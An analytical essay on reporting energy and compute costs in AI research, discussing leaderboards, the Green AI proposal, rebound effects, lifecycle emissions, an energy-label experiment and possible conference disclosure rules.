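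Watt-hours are more useful than the stars, which are also hard to compare across test dates. Gemma 3 4B has four stars and Phi-4 has one, although Gemma used more energy. The ratings are consistent with a scale that splits each test round's range, from lowest to highest result, into five equal steps. On that scale, one very inefficient model, like Granite in December, improves the other models' ratings.

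The ML.ENERGY benchmark, from the University of Michigan, consists of open-source measuring software and an online leaderboard (University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026)). The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026) announced version 3.0 in February 2026. The new version added models such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT OSS, problems that need long reasoning, and tests on both H100 GPUs and the newer B200. It also plots time against energy for reasoning models, so users can see how much extra electricity a faster answer takes. Anyone can run the benchmark on other hardware, so a laboratory with older GPUs will find it more useful than a fixed table.

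In *From votes to a leaderboard*, updated in June 2026, the French government site compar:IA lists a satisfaction score based on users' votes next to average energy per 1,000 tokens. According to the site, the votes reflect users' preferences, not whether answers are correct. Energy per token also doesn't show the extra energy used by long answers, which users may well prefer.

Other leaderboards give the cost per task in money, as Artificial Analysis does for Kimi K3. Unlike a price per token, this figure rises with the length of the answers, and testers can calculate it for closed models too. But it depends on the provider's prices, so a discount makes a model look more efficient even if it uses just as much electricity.

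### Accuracy and energy in one paper

*Engineering Sustainable Agents* shows what researchers can learn by measuring both. It compares four ways of giving a software task to a language model. One is a single query. The others use one, two or four agents, which are programs that call the model repeatedly, with roles such as programmer and reviewer. The team did 1,840 runs on five tasks, with six open-weight models of 4 to 20 billion parameters, two styles of prompt and three machines. For each combination of task and machine, they identified the configurations on the Pareto front.

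| Set-up | Average energy | Average time | Configurations on a Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single query | 1 | 1 | 36 |
| One agent | 1.20 times | 1.23 times | 23 |
| Two agents | 3.06 times | 3.32 times | 6 |
| Four agents | 6.36 times | 6.07 times | 1 |

A single query had the highest average accuracy on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, finding security flaws, four agents had an average F1 score of 55.4%, compared with 49.7% for a single query. The difference was not statistically significant, and the four agents used significantly more energy. A paper that reported only accuracy might have recommended four agents for that task.

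One of the team's tasks was to extract the fixed template from each line of a system's log. Including three examples in the prompt raised the share of exactly correct answers from 3.4% to 54.3% and also reduced energy use by 24% to 41%, depending on the machine.

The paper's way of picking one best configuration is less convincing. It scales accuracy, energy and time to the same range and averages them equally. Energy and time rise and fall together, so resource use in effect gets two thirds of the weight. For detecting faults in logs on the workstation, the score selects a configuration with an F1 of 4.9%, which is too low to be useful. A reader would do better to set a minimum accuracy and choose the configuration on the front that reaches it with the least energy or time.

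The results may not hold for much larger models, including the closed ones the team could not meter, because larger models might make better use of several agents.

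## The argument for reporting efficiency, and the objections

The best-known argument for reporting efficiency alongside accuracy is *Green AI* (2019, revised 2020), by Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI. It argues that researchers should judge one another's work by both, and that doing so would lower emissions and widen participation, so that "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" could write papers good enough for the leading conferences.

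### The Green AI proposal

Schwartz and colleagues use the name Red AI for research that gains accuracy mainly through massive computation. They cite an estimate that the computation behind leading models grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and point out that the returns diminish. In one object detection study, accuracy rose linearly while the number of training images grew exponentially. The 300,000-fold figure describes record-setting models, but a typical paper still uses about four GPUs.

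"Green AI" argues that research on training large models has become too dominant, but not that researchers should stop doing it. The paper calls such work valuable because it shows what more size, data and tuning can achieve. The 2020 version also praises the release of trained models, which saves others from training their own.

They describe the cost of a result with a simple relation:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

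R is the result, E the computation needed to process one example, D the number of training examples and H the number of hyperparameter experiments; ∝ means "is proportional to". If a new method halves E but its developers use four times as much data and run three times as many experiments, the result takes 0.5 × 4 × 3 = 6 times as much computation. Schwartz and colleagues observe that most research on efficiency tries to lower only E.

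The relation is an acknowledged simplification that leaves out the number of passes through the data and assumes that every experiment uses the same amount of compute. That assumption more than doubles the estimate for the LISA project. One full training run took about 120 GPU-hours and the team ran 4,789 jobs, so the relation gives about 575,000 GPU-hours. The logs show 240,000, because the average job took only about 50. The relation is useful for identifying what contributes to compute use, but a project's total has to come from its logs.

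To find out what researchers were aiming for, Schwartz and colleagues sampled 60 papers from ACL, NeurIPS and CVPR and noted whether each claimed better accuracy, better efficiency or both as its main contribution.

| Conference | Better accuracy | Better efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | 90% | 10% |
| NeurIPS | 80% | 55% |
| CVPR | 75% | 20% |

The NeurIPS figure for efficiency is high because many theoretical papers there prove how quickly an algorithm learns. All the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests 20 papers per conference. With so few papers, the true share behind CVPR's 75% could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The sample also shows only what authors were trying to improve, and a paper that aims for accuracy can still report its GPU-hours.

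### Four premises

The argument for reporting efficiency depends on four premises:

1. The measures that researchers publish influence what they work on.
2. Most papers do not show what their results cost in computation and energy.
3. Researchers can measure these costs well enough to compare methods.
4. Reporting them takes less effort than it saves.

The first premise is plausible but has the least evidence. Nobody appears to have tested whether disclosure leads researchers to develop more efficient methods. Schwartz and colleagues note that popular leaderboards listed accuracy and left out efficiency. This is consistent with the focus on accuracy in the papers they sampled, but researchers may have pursued accuracy for other reasons. The EfficientNet image classifiers, which came from a search that rewarded low FLOPs, show that a measure can shape a design. Developers also have a reason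 to save electricity even if they publish nothing, because they pay for it. Google cut the energy of a median prompt 33-fold in the year before it published the figure.

The evidence for the second premise is strong, at least for energy. McGinness and colleagues found that about 1% of NeurIPS 2025 papers mentioned environmental impact. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the 396 papers from a 2025 conference on AI in education. Most projects used language models, but few authors reported their computing resources and almost none discussed environmental impact. Hardware details are easier to find. About half of the language-processing papers from 2025 name their GPUs and give the number used. Readers can rarely find the total for a whole project.

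The third premise holds for only some comparisons. Researchers using one machine and one measuring tool can reliably detect large savings and can often detect savings of 20%. Between laboratories, differences in hardware and system boundaries can easily affect the reported figures more than the choice between two methods does. For closed models, estimates for the same experiment can differ tenfold. A paper's own comparison of two methods is therefore much more trustworthy than a ranking that combines figures from many papers.

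CVPR's compute form gives some idea of the effort involved in the fourth premise. According to CVPR, authors need about five minutes for the compulsory part and another 10 to 15 for the optional section on the final model and the strongest method compared with it. Completing both parts would take at most 20 minutes per paper, or between 4,000 and 5,400 hours in total for all 16,092 submissions. These times assume that authors kept records during the project. If the published figures stop one reader from spending a week trying to run a method that needs far more GPUs than they have, they save more time than the author spent on the form. The premise is much weaker for a rule that requires authors to run new experiments.

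### Efficient models may get more use

In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford argue that making AI more efficient may not reduce its total resource use. Greater efficiency lowers the price of a service, and people may then use more of it. Economists call this a rebound effect, or Jevons' paradox if total consumption rises. The paradox is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption.

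*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: efficiency improves, and demand is elastic, meaning that people buy noticeably more when the price falls. A short calculation shows how much depends on the elasticity, ε. If the price of a task falls in proportion to the energy it needs, and ε is constant, then:

New total energy / old total energy = (new energy per task / old energy per task)^(1 − ε)

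The table shows what happens when the energy per task falls by half.

| Elasticity (ε) | Number of tasks | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 50% of the old total |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 71% |
| 1 | Twice as many | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as many | 141% |

Total energy rises only if ε is above 1, and there is little evidence on whether this is true of AI. Luccioni and colleagues point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though GPUs had become more efficient. But companies were also finding new uses for AI and investing heavily in it, so shipments might have grown without any gain in efficiency. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (2026) sets Google's 33-fold cut beside the company's warning that rising energy demand may make its emissions harder to reduce, but that demand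 might also be rising for other reasons. A review of the field, *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), describes environmental research on these systemic effects as limited and "predominantly conceptual".

Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency was largely enough in the past to contain the environmental impact of growing computation, and that alarming forecasts from the dot-com boom of the early 2000s proved wrong, but they doubt that this will continue with generative AI. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* is more pessimistic. It predicts that even if hardware became 10 times as efficient and software 1,000 times, the gains would mostly lead to longer reasoning and wider use.

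Rebounds can also happen inside a laboratory. In *Efficiency is Not Enough* (2023), Wright, Igel and colleagues imagine a researcher who improves a model so that it trains on one GPU instead of two and in half the time. Each run now takes a quarter of the GPU-hours, so the researcher tries more hyperparameters and trains for longer, and ends up using more energy than before. In the Green AI relation, E falls to a quarter, but if H rises fivefold, the total is 25% higher.

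Many academic laboratories have a few GPUs that are always busy. A method that needs a quarter of the computation would let such a laboratory run four times as many experiments, but it would save almost no electricity. This rebound defeats the Green AI proposal's environmental aim, though it serves the proposal's aim of wider participation.

A possible rebound is a good reason not to promise that efficient methods will cut total emissions. The figures are still worth reporting, because nobody can measure a rebound without knowing both the energy per task and the number of tasks. Luccioni and colleagues themselves want companies to publish much more detail about energy and use.

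### Efficiency is only part of sustainability

Wright and colleagues give two further reasons why a more efficient method may not be better for the environment: the usual measures can mislead, and they leave out much of the damage. The researchers examined 423,624 small image-recognition networks from a public dataset that records how much energy each took to train. Networks with the same number of parameters differed widely in training time and energy.

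Some techniques save energy at one stage of a model's life by using more at another. In knowledge distillation, for example, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model uses less energy to run, but developers need the large one first. Energy figures also leave out mining, water and electronic waste. Wright and colleagues cite estimates that manufacturing accounts for about 10% of emissions from data centres but 40 to 80% of those from devices such as phones and sensors. Moving a model from a data centre to a phone could therefore save electricity but increase manufacturing emissions by raising demand for devices.

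Given these points, a paper can support the claim "Our method used 30% less GPU energy than AdamW on the same server", but not "Our method is sustainable". Wright and colleagues advise researchers to say exactly what is efficient and not to treat efficiency as sustainability, though they do not want researchers to abandon efficiency. They also blame missing data for the 88-fold disagreement over the emissions of the Evolved Transformer search, which is an argument for more disclosure.

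### One training run, many users

A large training run may be worthwhile if many people use the result. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) covers 26 language models that researchers trained to study how small design choices affect the way models handle long texts. The team estimates that training took about 170,000 H100 hours and emitted 42.63 tonnes of CO2, not counting initial experiments, evaluation and some additional runs. It released all the models, including versions saved during training, hoping that reuse would spread the emissions across more research. If ten other groups used them, each of the eleven groups would account for about 3.9 tonnes. But reuse avoids emissions only if those groups would otherwise have trained similar models.

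Heavy use can also justify more energy for training. Suppose one model takes 1,000 kWh to train and 1 watt-hour per answer, while another takes 3,000 kWh to train but only 0.5 watt-hours per answer. The second model uses less energy in total once it has given more than 4 million answers. A paper that reported only training would make the second model look three times as wasteful. This is a strong objection to judging models by training energy alone, and authors can address it by reporting training and inference separately. Readers can then apply their own estimate of how much they will use the model.

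The answer often depends mainly on inference. Wright and colleagues report that running a model can account for up to 90% of its lifetime computation. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) cites an estimate that inference accounts for 60% of AI's total energy use. Companies also do most of the largest training runs, so the experiments behind academic papers probably account for a small share of AI's electricity. If each of the 5,285 papers at NeurIPS 2025 had used the typical four GPUs, together they would have used about 21,000, less than 1% of the number Nvidia shipped in 2024. This estimate leaves out the few papers, almost all from industry, that used very large clusters.

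Academic research accounts for a small share of AI's electricity use, so a reporting rule for papers would save little electricity directly. It could save more indirectly, because companies adopt published methods, and a small efficiency improvement in a service with millions of users can save more energy than was used to develop it. For these indirect savings, the most useful figure to report is the energy needed to run the method at a realistic size. Academic research's small share of electricity use also doesn't weaken the argument that reporting could widen participation in research.

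### Exploration, poorer laboratories and secrecy

New ideas often look inefficient at first, because nobody has yet optimised the code or found good settings. If reviewers marked papers down for heavy computation, researchers would have a reason to improve familiar methods instead of trying new ones, and to leave failed runs out of their totals, which reviewers could rarely check. This objection applies to penalties, not to disclosure. CVPR tells authors that it does not penalise heavy computation and that such work can lead to important advances.

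Laboratories with old GPUs may use more electricity than others for the same calculation, so a ranking by energy could embarrass researchers who cannot afford newer ones. Reporting FLOPs as well shows how much of the difference comes from hardware. Wealthy laboratories also have an advantage in competing on efficiency, because finding an efficient design can take a great deal of computation. Schwartz and colleagues mention a Google project that trained over 12,800 networks to find better designs. If papers report only the computation used for the final model, such a project appears to have used little. Including H, the number of experiments, makes the comparison fairer to a laboratory that could afford to run only ten.

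CVPR avoids embarrassing individual authors by keeping the forms from reviewers and publishing only combined results. Its programme committee released a compute report on 28 October 2026. Keeping the forms confidential protects poorer laboratories, but readers cannot learn from combined results how much compute a particular method uses. Figures in each paper would be more useful. Disclosure can also help authors with little hardware, since reviewers who know that a team has four old GPUs have less reason to ask for an experiment that needs 64.

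Companies often regard such figures as trade secrets, and CVPR accepted this as a reason to omit them. A company could often publish a ratio, such as 0.7 times the FLOPs of the baseline, without revealing the size of its cluster. That would be enough to judge a claim that the new method is more efficient, though not to reproduce the work.

Researchers who use closed models can sometimes report partial figures for usage and emissions. *In the Blind* (2026), a study of machine translation, lists tokens and emissions for its experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using data from the service provider. Eight sets of experiments together used 66 million tokens and emitted 1.18 kg of CO2-equivalent. The least demanding set emitted 0.06 kg and the most demanding 0.26 kg. The paper describes this audit as incomplete but useful for estimating the impact of different set-ups. Emissions were almost exactly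 proportional to tokens, at about 0.018 kg per million, so the token counts alone would have supported the same comparison.

### An experiment with energy labels

Klesel and Messer tested how people respond to energy information when they choose an AI model. They recruited 367 people in the United Kingdom through an online platform, paid each £1 for about ten minutes, and excluded two who said they had not answered honestly. Everyone chose between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Participants did not know that both were GPT-4o mini. A randomly selected 173 participants also saw energy grades in the style of the European Union's appliance label, with an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star one. The other 192 saw only the stars.

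Among people who saw just the stars, 4.7% chose the three-star model, compared with 39.3% of those who also saw the energy grades. The odds of choosing it, meaning the number who did divided by the number who did not, were about 12.9 times as high with the energy grades (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 27.2). The effect was stronger among people who were more concerned about the environment.

This is clear evidence that a label can change a choice, but the study's design made a large effect more likely. Both models were free, so people who saw only the stars had almost no reason to choose the lower-rated one. Even with the label, 61% chose the five-star model.

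Among participants who saw the label, those who chose the efficient model were less satisfied than those who chose the other model (median scores of 5.33 and 6.00) and rated their model's quality lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, since the two models were identical. This is reasonable, but participants chose their own model, so the two sets of people may have differed from the start. In a rebound, the efficient model's users would have sent more or longer prompts. They did not do so to a significant degree, but the test had so little chance of detecting a small difference that it provides almost no evidence about rebounds.

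The experiment is only indirect evidence about research. Its participants chose a free tool for a short task with nothing at stake, whereas an author may spend months on a method and needs the paper to succeed. Participants also saw a grade from A to G, while a paper would give kilowatt-hours or FLOPs, which readers have to interpret. Reviewers judge other people's work with the results in front of them, rather than choosing a model for themselves. If the lower ratings carried over to reviewing, a label such as "efficient" might make a method seem weaker than it is.

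A conference could test this by showing the energy and compute figures to a random half of reviewers and comparing the scores that both halves give the same papers. Testing whether disclosure changes what authors work on next would take longer.

### Three possible rules

The least demanding rule would require authors to disclose how much energy and compute their experiments used. Readers could use these figures to plan and reproduce experiments even if publishing them did not influence the direction of research, and even if figures from different laboratories were not precisely comparable. The arguments support this rule for any paper whose results depend on substantial computation, and none of the objections defeats it, provided that authors can give estimates, explain omissions and report development separately from final runs.

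A stronger rule would require authors to compare methods using equal amounts of compute, ideally at several compute budgets. If a new method uses twice as much compute per example as an old one, then with the same data it should get half as many tuning experiments. Otherwise, any improvement may come from the extra tuning.

Comparing methods at equal energy or compute budgets takes more work, since authors may have to tune and run the older method themselves. They should therefore choose budgets they can manage and limit their claims to that range. The arguments for equal budgets apply when a paper claims that one method is better than another, but not when it presents a theoretical result or shows for the first time that something is possible.

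The strongest rule would allow energy and compute use to count in acceptance decisions. Schwartz and colleagues ask for a mild version in their 2020 article, in which reviewers would credit a gain in efficiency even if accuracy does not improve. Reviewers can do this fairly if the paper compares the methods using equal energy or compute on the same hardware. Crediting efficiency might help researchers with few GPUs, who seem to be at a disadvantage now, judging by the correlation that *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* reports between acceptance and GPU count.

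The arguments for reporting efficiency do not support rejecting papers for using a lot of computation. Reviewers would have to compare figures from different laboratories, which current measurements rarely allow, and authors would have a reason to underreport their use. Such rejections would also penalize large training runs whose models save many other people from training their own.
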